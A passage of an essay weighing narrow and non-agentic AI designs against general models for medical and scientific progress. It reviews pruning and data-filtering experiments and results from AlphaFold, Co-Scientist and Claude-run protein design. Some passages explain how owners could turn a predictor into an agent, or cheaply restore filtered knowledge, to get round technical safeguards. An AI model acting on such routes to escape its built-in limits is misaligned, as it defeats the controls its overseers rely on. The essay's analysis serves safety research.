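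The share might be so small because a predictor could steer events only if its errors all pushed the same way. If it made 100 small errors, each equally likely to lean in either direction, the chance that all of them favoured one particular outcome would be 1 in 2^100. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that both directions are equally likely. Training doesn't choose a predictor at random, and if anything in the process rewarded steering, a very rare kind of system could become the usual result.

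The most recent work on that weakness is a formal safety case that Bengio's team published in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a mathematical framework for honest prediction without goals. It traces the danger to training AI to imitate people and to bring about outcomes, and the new design aims to avoid both. The mathematical argument holds only if its assumptions do, and the 2025 paper warned that agent-like behaviour might arise in several subtle ways.

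Bengio now presents the system as a possible basis for agents as well as something that answers questions. In an interview recorded in April 2026, which Wiblin (2026) introduces, he says that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. His earlier talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, already described non-agentic AI as the first step towards safe agents and as a way of monitoring unsafe ones.

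A program could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve an aim, then carrying out the best one. Carrying out the action is the agent's version of the second step in Karnofsky's recipe. The predictor still has no aim of its own. A developer could have it estimate the harm each action might do and block the dangerous ones, but a careless developer could leave out that check. So Bengio seems to agree with Gwern that people will want agents, and hopes to give them a better one.

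Wiblin also reports that critics say the guarantees would be less solid in practice, and that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Arriving late would be less of a problem under a slowdown like the one *AI 2040* describes.

### What would keep each design within bounds

A safeguard can be technical, if it is built into the system; economic, if exceeding the limits is unprofitable; or legal, if someone enforces a rule. Most of the proposals depend on more than one kind.

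| Design | Is it narrow? | Does it act by itself? | Technical safeguard | Economic safeguard | Legal safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow medical AI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Yes | Not necessarily | It lacks skills outside its field | A specialist may be cheaper to run | A rule against broadening it |
| Tool AI (*Keep the Future Human*) | Not always | Only within guaranteed limits | Proofs, and limits built into chips | Developers of riskier systems pay for any harm | Caps on computing power, and stricter rules for riskier systems |
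| Tool-mode AGI (Karnofsky) | No | No | Programmers leave out the step that acts | None | Measures to stop people launching agents |
| AI services (Drexler) | Each part is bounded, the whole is not | Some parts do | Fixed components that check one another | Work outside the task is waste | Existing rules on human oversight |
| Scientist AI (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*) | No | Not in its original form | Training for honest prediction, with few ways to act | None | Control over who can use and modify it |

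The technical safeguards mainly protect against a system that goes wrong by accident. They do little to stop an owner who has a copy of the model and wants an agent, because adding Karnofsky's missing step or putting a predictor in a loop takes only a short piece of code. Narrowness is harder to undo. Putting a protein model in a loop can't make it run a company, because it lacks the necessary knowledge. An owner would have to train it on much more data, which takes time and computing power that a regulator might notice.

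Drexler is unusual in expecting economics to favour the bounded version. Gwern expects the opposite, and on autonomy the products now on sale mostly support him. *Keep the Future Human* proposes using liability law to change the incentive. A company that built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means it would pay for any harm the system caused even if nobody had been careless. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits. If an autonomous research agent cost far more to insure than an advisory one, some buyers would settle for the advisory one. Liability works only for harms that a company can pay for, which the loss of humanity is not, so Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI.

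Medicine already has some of the legal safeguards. A system that designs a drug can't give it to patients by itself, because ethics committees, drug regulators and doctors all have to agree first. Those rules cover what happens to patients, but they don't limit how broad the model may be or what else its owner does with it.

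## Experiments on separating one skill from general ability

Soares's objection to Drexler's services holds only if nobody can build great skill in one field without also building general ability. Researchers have begun to test this on neural networks, the type of software behind nearly all current AI. A developer who wants a narrow network can train it on one field from the start, cut down a general network, or train a general network without the subjects it shouldn't know. Most experiments use networks far smaller than the leading products, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

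### Why a narrow skill may need broader training

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried training networks on a single skill from the start, but this failed on an artificial puzzle. Tegmark campaigns against superintelligence, so he had reason to hope that it would work.

In the puzzle, a network receives a row of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches. Each switch goes with a group of four positions in the row. If one switch is on, the network has to output whether that switch's group contains an odd or an even number of ones. If all four are on, it has to do the same for the 16 positions together. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

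Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four easy versions and the hard version together, and 27 of them learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. When they trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, none had learned it after two billion examples.

Learning the easy versions first probably makes the hard version easier to learn. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned the four groups only has to combine their four answers. Networks with two hidden layers, which can find the four answers in one layer and combine them in the next, also learned the hard version much faster than networks with one.

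If medicine works like this puzzle, a model trained only to design cancer drugs might never become good at it. But the broader training in the experiment covered only the simpler skills that make up the hard one. By analogy, a drug-design model might need to learn chemistry and cell biology first. The result gives no reason to think it would need law or computer hacking. Michaud and colleagues also call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

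Experiments on real data gave similar but less dramatic results. *SPT* (2026) compared language models that had the same training budget but different mixtures of general text and material about carrying out tasks as an agent. Mixtures with 20% to 50% specialised material did better on agent tasks than either kind alone. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) found that a model for pulse-sensor data learned faster if it started from a model trained on many kinds of measurement. The broad training saved time, but the study didn't show that the specialist model needed it to succeed.

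Specialising a model too much can also make it less useful in its own field. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a general model retrained on one set of chemistry tasks became much better at them, but worse at other chemistry tests and at unrelated subjects.

### Cutting a general model down to one field

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model and then keep only the useful part. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that matter least for the desired skill, often with a little more training to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the general model's answers in one field.

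Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share neurons, which makes it harder to prune one and keep another. They taught networks two separate families of puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill. Some of the second skill often survived because the two were entangled, although this varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point. The problem went away when, before pruning, they trained the networks further on the first skill with a penalty that pushed unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and the second skill didn't come back.

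On more realistic tasks, pruning beat distillation. Michaud and colleagues tried to make small networks that recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning could do this reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but distillation and training from scratch couldn't. They also pruned a version of Meta's Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of further training, the pruned model did better than networks distilled from a Llama model eight times as large. This comparison leaves out the training of the original general model, so it suits someone who already has one.

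Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what the digit and Python networks could still do outside their fields, so the results show that the networks were small and competent, but not that they were narrow. Deleting random parts of the Llama model and then retraining it also worked about as well as deleting the least useful parts and retraining, which suggests that the model had no distinct set of "Python neurons" to keep.

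*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) did measure the loss outside the chosen field, using much larger models. These were mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Jha deleted the experts that contributed least to a sample of mostly coding-related text. The table shows the results for a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 36 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher is worse.

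| Experts kept | Score on HumanEval+ (coding) | Score on MBPP+ (coding) | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.0 |
| 37.5% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 31.0 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.9 |

With half its experts removed, the model coded almost as well as before but was much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. This is good evidence that a developer can partly separate one skill from the rest, even in a fairly large model. But being worse at predicting conversation doesn't show that the model has lost any particular dangerous ability. Keeping the coding skill is also a problem, because a model that codes well can write the short program that turns a model into an agent.

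The method of choosing experts that worked best on Qwen scored 12.8 points lower than another method on Google's Gemma. Deleting experts at random ruined both models, and *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports early damage from random deletion in biomedicine too. These results seem to contradict those of Michaud and colleagues, but both could be right because Michaud and colleagues deleted much smaller parts and retrained the model afterwards.

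A developer also has limited control over which skills pruning removes. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), models pruned to translate some languages kept their skill in others that the researchers hadn't used to choose the experts. That's useful in a translator, but it would be a problem if the developer had meant to remove the remaining skill.

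Part of the difficulty is that experts don't normally correspond to subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that specialisation lies in particular neurons within and across experts, not in whole experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that ordinary experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and proper names. When they changed the training so that all the words in a document had to use the same pool of experts, the experts specialised in subjects such as health or US politics, even though nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

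Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered an ordinary model's scores on tests in the chosen field by about 10 percentage points, but lowered EMO's by only about one. With an eighth of the experts, the ordinary model's scores fell by about 15 points and EMO's by about three. The complete EMO model performed about as well as an ordinary one, so developers may be able to make models easier to divide without losing much performance. However, EMO has only 14 billion parameters, and the main tests measured the abilities the smaller versions kept rather than those they had lost.

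Michaud and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for uncertainty, which is that it's unclear where a general model's ability comes from. If the model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the ones a doctor needs. But if its ability comes from a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model as strong as the general one may be hard to build. The pruning results fit the first explanation better, at least for coding, but they can't show whether it holds for drug research, which may draw on many more skills at once.

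### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Developers can also keep a model ignorant of a subject by filtering out text about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without the 8% to 9% of documents that contained several terms from a warning list. On the harder of two tests of the removed subject, the filtered models scored no better than guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests, which ranged from law and history to common sense about physical objects.

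The unfiltered model didn't know much about the subject, though. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it answered about half the questions on the public version of the test. Guessing gets a quarter of them right, and always picking the longest answer gets 46%. They excluded questions that models could answer by such tricks, but the experiment still provides little evidence about removing expert knowledge from a model that would otherwise have it.

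Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their knowledge of biology. They filtered individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on Indian and American medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It was slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects.

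Both experiments remove one subject from a general model. Someone building a narrow medical AI wants to keep one subject and remove nearly everything else, and neither experiment tests removing that much. They offer more support for building a model with broad scientific knowledge that doesn't know how to make weapons or break into computers.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a way to offer several such products at once. During training, they put knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into separate modules that a developer can switch off. A vaccine laboratory could use the version with virology while the public used one without it. A single model trained this way worked nearly as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train.

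Filtering training data can also make an already specialized model narrower. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with and without data on viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained 36% as much skill as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

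Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As models grow, unfiltered ones learn more about a subject and filtered ones fall further behind them. This is encouraging, but the largest model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a trillion-parameter model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unanswered questions whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, and whether they can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. The first concern has a mild precedent. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from stray sentences in them.

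Thorough filtering is difficult. Bengio and colleagues consider it effective against some unwanted abilities, but warn that it can be expensive, make mistakes and lower the quality of the remaining data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one filter for hazardous biology catches 98% of the documents it should, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. In their own experiment, they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. A weaker filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A third approach confined what the model learned from biology articles to a small part of the network, then deleted that part. Compared with either filter, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it made training on general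 knowledge about 6% slower.

Filtering is also less effective if a model can look things up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about the removed subject well when given the relevant passage, because they could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abusive text. If so, a developer probably couldn't rely on filtering to make a model passive.

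Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. The usual methods seem to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and it can return even when nobody tries to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the later methods they tested, and Shilov and colleagues found their own approach about seven times as durable as a leading one. But even filtering offers limited protection once people have their own copies of a model. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the missing skill took few resources at every model size they tried. A narrow model is therefore easier to broaden than it first appears, at least when the missing subject is close to what the model already knows.

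### Specialist and general models on the same tasks

Testing a specialist and a general model on the same problems can show which performs better today, but rarely why, because the models usually differ in size, age and training as well as breadth. The results also depend on whether the task is mainly about language or about molecules and genes.

General models tend to do better than specialised ones at tasks based on language. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could reason from experimental evidence, including images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%, and the best of them scored 29.0%. Knowing scientific terms is not enough to interpret an experiment. But the models also differed in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialisation.

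*A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (2026) also reports that general models answered medical questions better than BioGPT, a specialist model trained on biomedical papers. However, the general models had extra training on medical questions and BioGPT didn't. The result shows that training on many biomedical papers isn't enough to answer such questions well, but it doesn't show that a specialist with the same extra training would do worse than the general models.

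In *MolRGen* (2026), specialised machine-learning models predicted the properties of molecules better than every language model tested, especially when the answer was a number rather than a category. Language models often read a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. According to *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), they struggle to recognise the small groups of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves.

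Better inputs can reduce general models' disadvantage against specialist ones. *MolE-RAG* (2026) gave general models relevant chemical information with each question. These models closed most of the gap on numerical predictions and on three of six classification tasks, but the specialists stayed ahead on toxicity, which matters a great deal in choosing a drug. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) gave a language model the molecule's structure as well as text. The resulting model, specialised in molecules, scored higher at predicting properties than the general language models it was compared with.

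Genetic data also seems to require special training. According to *GenomeQA* (2026), the models with strong results on standard genome tests were either trained on DNA or heavily adapted to it. Some of them combine a DNA model with a general language model, so models with this training need not be narrow.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) makes the strongest case for breadth on biological data. It compares a very large general model, also called Intern-S1-Pro, with a specialist called Biology-Instruction. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on a protein fluorescence test, and 72.70 to 19.79 on an enzyme function test. The comparison is fairer than most because both models learned from the same biological information, though the general model's version was worded more fluently. However, the general model was also much larger, which may explain its higher scores better than its breadth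 does.

*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) presents SciReasoner, a model of intermediate breadth trained for chemistry, biology and materials science. It matched or beat specialists on 26 of 33 tasks and beat general language models on 75 of 86. The general models were competitive mainly at describing molecules in words and some question answering. The results suggest that scientific AI could be broad within science without leading in other areas, though these tests don't show how much SciReasoner can do outside science.

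In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined specialist and general models on three clinical decision tasks and got significantly better results than with either kind alone. This counts against using only special-purpose AI in medicine, because the best system included a general model. It's less of a problem for Aguirre, who would allow general models up to about human level, though the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger general model would have helped the patients more.

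## Which kind of system has produced results in medicine and science

Test scores are only indirect evidence of what AI can add to medicine. The discoveries scientists have made with these systems, and how those discoveries were confirmed, are more informative. Special-purpose systems have the longest record in biology, general models have produced the most famous results in mathematics, and much of the newest work in drug discovery combines the two.

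### AlphaFold and its successors

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a scientific contest in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that they trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes. By then, scientists had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, and a single one could take months or years of laboratory work. The network also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that change together over time often touch in the folded shape. The team had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins and used the most confident predictions as extra training material. The training data covered only proteins, so the network learned nothing about language, law or how to run a laboratory.

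The contest, called CASP, was a blind test using protein shapes that laboratories had recently determined but not yet published, so nobody could have trained on the answers. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* also calls the accuracy unprecedented, based on 96 test proteins. AlphaFold did much worse on proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and on those whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

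DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers have used them, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold*. They cite the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, whose shape scientists had been unable to determine for decades until AlphaFold helped. Drug designers can use that shape to look for new heart treatments, but they still have to find them.

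It's less clear how much AlphaFold has sped up research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* finds that the rate at which laboratories determine protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since the predictions came out in 2021. But Hassabis and colleagues cite an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which suggests that scientists who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new structures. The analysis, described in *Impacts of AI in science*, covers 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. DeepMind supported it but didn't control it. Both findings could be true if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. The 40% difference would then be partly due to who uses AlphaFold, and the nearly unchanged overall rate would be the better guide to its effect on output.

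AlphaFold has made a difference even though the total hasn't changed. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that scientists use AlphaFold's predictions as starting points when they turn X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional shape. By the end of the period studied, more than half of new structures for proteins with no solved relative relied on an AlphaFold starting point. The most successful narrow system in biology has therefore helped people do experiments but hasn't yet replaced many of those experiments.

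DeepMind's later models cover more of biology. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. AlphaProteo designs new proteins that stick to a chosen target, including targets involved in cancer and diabetes. AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome help researchers judge which genetic mutations cause disease. DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on measurements of gene activity in human and mouse cells, and it can process up to a million letters of DNA at once. These models are all broader than a system that predicts the structures of single proteins, but none can do general tasks such as planning a clinical trial or writing an email.

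AlphaFold may also be a poor guide to what narrow AI can do elsewhere. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* says that narrow AI suits problems that block progress across a whole field, have a vast number of possible answers and come with good training data. Protein folding met all three conditions. Many medical problems lack good training data. For example, there is no large set of successful Alzheimer's treatments for a network to learn from.

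### Research assistants built on general models

General models can attempt problems that have no such archive, because they can draw on the published literature. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that all run on Gemini, the company's general model. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how they divide the work. A supervisor agent breaks the scientist's goal into steps and assigns them to the other agents. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third ranks the hypotheses through a tournament of paired debates, and a fourth combines and improves the winners. The system uses most of its computing power to check hypotheses, partly by searching the web and databases of molecules and proteins.

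Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), Co-Scientist proposed new uses for existing drugs, cancer specialists chose which proposals to test, and laboratory experiments confirmed the predictions. The specialists deserve some of the credit, because they could discard bad ideas before anyone tested them. The experiments took place outside the body, and a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish can still fail in a patient.

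Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that the hypotheses were mostly straightforward, such as "this drug will work for that". Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse covered in the same article, also interprets the results of certain kinds of experiment. It suggested follow-up studies that identified possible new drug targets, though Nature Asia (2026) notes that any treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A well-read specialist with enough time might have thought of many of these ideas, but few have that time, so a system that searches the literature for them is still useful.

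OpenAI took a different approach in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, which it made by fine-tuning an existing model, or giving it extra training, on biochemistry, genetics and protein engineering. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* calls it the company's first domain-specific series, but OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) says the updated version includes the general model GPT-5.5's ability to write software and operate other programs. It beat GPT-5.5 by one to eight percentage points on OpenAI's own tests, so most of its skill seems to come from the general model.

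The most interesting test of GPT-Rosalind used unpublished RNA sequences, which the model couldn't have memorised. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares the model's results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of ten attempts beat more than 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and about 84% at designing new ones. Counting only the best of ten overstates the model's skill unless the experts also had ten tries. The test measured skill and didn't produce a treatment.

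### What the mathematical results add

General models have a much stronger record in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the proof the end of an extraordinary six months. OpenAI's systems had settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, in September. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

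General models solved these problems first, and no system built only for mathematics has a comparable record. This weakens the claim that special-purpose tools can match general ones in every field, because mathematics ought to suit a narrow system. It needs no laboratory, and people have been writing it down for thousands of years.

Breadth may have helped, but perhaps only breadth within mathematics. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. A system that knows the whole subject is more likely to find such a link. But knowing about contract law or cooking seems unlikely to help, and a model trained on all of mathematics and little else might have found the proof too. A person may even have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had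 shared his own work on it with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft.

The proof is weaker evidence about laboratory science because people could check it so quickly. Alpöge wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Volunteers certified it within about a day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis and not a subtly different one. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and several independently written programs checked its logic. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that most of his checks had finished on the day of the release.

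A model working in Lean can also test its ideas easily as it goes and abandon the ones that fail. Everything it needs follows from a few axioms, whereas many of the facts needed in medicine are still unknown, and researchers have to measure them in cells, animals or people. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that solves such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

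The proof also matters to opponents of superintelligence for another reason. Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a machine that turned the solar system into a giant computer to prove the hypothesis. Claude found a proof without doing anything like that, which is mildly reassuring. But a mathematician guided it, and the result is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

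### General models that run special-purpose ones

In many of the newest systems, a general model plans the work and uses special-purpose models as tools. For example, a researcher can ask Anthropic's Claude Science for a promising drug compound in a single instruction, and the software runs the analysis by itself (MedCity News, 2026). OpenAI offers an add-on that connects its models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, and Google is testing AlphaFold as a tool that Co-Scientist can use.

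The best-documented example is an Anthropic experiment, published in August 2026, in which Claude had to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Claude chose where on each target to attach, then ran publicly available specialist models. Some proposed a shape, others found a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and others predicted how the protein and its target would fit together. Claude repeated this cycle several times and picked the best designs. People wrote long instructions at the start, then did little except approve requests for access and keep the computers running.

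Two outside companies then made the proteins and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 stuck to their target, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. It failed on a bacterial protein whose smooth surface has few places for a designed protein to attach. Results also varied with the model and the amount of computing power, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Who planned the work | Computing power available | Designs that stuck to the target |
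|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets at once | Up to 12,500 chip-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets at once | Up to 12,500 chip-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | Up to 2,500 chip-hours per target | 35.1% |
| Typical past projects | Varied | 10–15% |

The success rate for past projects comes from a public collection with different targets and budgets, so it can't show that a general model doubles or triples the rate. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, 40% of Claude's designs for one target worked, against 3.7% of those in an open competition, but the entrants may have had far less computing power. A fair test would give human experts the same specialist models, targets and number of chip-hours as Claude.

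The comparisons between Anthropic's own models are more useful. They show that a less capable planner was nearly as good at this job as a more capable one, and sometimes better. Replacing Opus 4.8 with the more capable Mythos Preview raised the success rate by only four percentage points. Working on one target at a time, with more than twice the computing power for each, raised it by another eight, although the sets of targets differed slightly. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, the protein that the drug Humira blocks, where Mythos Preview failed.

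### What would be lost without the planner

Special-purpose models would remain useful even without a general model to run them. Millions of researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions directly, and specialists can operate the protein-design models themselves. Anthropic says this usually takes days and often weeks, whereas Claude took one or two days per session. Laboratory tests take weeks either way. If an expert needed three weeks for the design and the laboratory needed another three (invented figures), Claude would cut the total from six weeks to a little over three. That would greatly shorten one early stage of a process that, according to OpenAI, averages 10 to 15 years in the United States.

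General models can also do work that no protein model can. Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that Anthropic bought in October 2026, was developing treatments for two rare muscle-wasting diseases. Its founder hired 11 outside laboratories and used Claude to help manage contracts and deliveries and coordinate the experiments. One treatment went from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months, according to *英伟达、字节、谷歌，涌入“救命”的生意* (2026), a report in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. A larger company could have hired people to do what Claude did, but a single founder probably couldn't have, so giving up general models would also mean losing small teams' ability to work on neglected diseases.

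Established laboratories use general models in similar ways. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that analyse and label data and coordinate research, jobs that can otherwise stretch a project into years. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) covers partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines. Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) reports results from Anthropic's drug work, including a case in which scientists, with Claude's help, made components of a cancer therapy 70% smaller while increasing cell activity tenfold. Much of the remaining benefit is help with office work, which is less impressive but saves scientists time.

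Some of these savings are smaller than they appear. In Anthropic's chemistry experiment, Claude Opus 5 took 23 minutes to interpret one kind of measurement of a compound and 19 minutes to interpret another. It put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's written report took four days, but the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for each measurement of the first kind. Much of the delay probably came from samples waiting their turn, and better scheduling might have removed some of it without AI.

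A ban on superintelligence wouldn't cover these planners, because neither Opus 4.8 nor Mythos Preview is superintelligent. A stricter rule might, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. Aguirre's scheme, which wouldn't allow a system to combine high levels of breadth, autonomy and ability, is harder to apply. Claude has very broad knowledge, worked for up to two days without scientific guidance, and designed proteins about as well as leading experts, but it combined all three properties at a high level only for one kind of task. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite such systems as evidence that medicine can advance without superintelligence, but they can't call them narrow tools.

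### Where the money goes

General systems receive most of the money, so they have had more chances to succeed. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) lists some of the year's largest investments in drug-discovery AI. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in November. Boltz, which makes open models of biological molecules, raised $110 million. In the same week, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic spends only part of its money on biology, but improvements to its general models can also help biologists.

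The size of the funding gap isn't good evidence of which approach is better for patients, because general models also attract money for uses outside medicine. Investors may still have chosen general systems because they work better. Liu Wei, who invested in several early drug-discovery companies, told 中国新闻周刊 that their models usually handled one task and had to be retrained on newly prepared data for each new one. GPT-3's release in 2020 inspired him to help found a company that would train one broad model for the life sciences. The need to retrain for each task is a sensible objection to extreme specialisation, but not to a model that covers all of biology and little else.

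Narrow and general systems may soon become harder to compare. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks smaller specialist companies have only a short time to show they offer something the large AI laboratories can't build or buy. If most of them fail or are sold, later results will come almost entirely from general systems, regardless of what narrow ones might have achieved.

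Narrow systems might need data more than they need extra computing power. Training one AlphaFold 2 model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or roughly 34,000 core-hours. A two-day session of Claude's protein-design work could use more computing power than that, because it could run for up to 12,500 hours on H100 chips, each of which is many times faster than one of those cores. AlphaFold's most expensive input was the archive of protein shapes, which laboratories around the world took decades to build.

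Investing as much in narrow AI as in general models would probably mean paying for data archives like the one used to train AlphaFold, but for other areas of medicine, such as how thousands of compounds affect human cells. Nobody has spent money on this at a similar scale, so we don't know how many more successes like AlphaFold it would produce. General models could also use the new data, which would make it hard to tell how much of any later success came from using narrow systems.

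## Whether more intelligence would speed up cures

People who say that refusing superintelligence would cause deaths usually assume that a shortage of intelligence holds medicine back. If medicine is mainly short of other things, such as good data or time to test drugs on patients, a superintelligence might not cure diseases much faster than existing tools, and refusing it would cause fewer deaths than they expect. In Bostrom's mortality model, this could determine whether success gives people 1,400 more years or 60.

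### The case that medicine is short of other things

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (also known as "AI vs Cancer") is a March 2026 essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded start-ups. She directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so she isn't neutral. But most of her argument is about medicine, and readers can check much of it.

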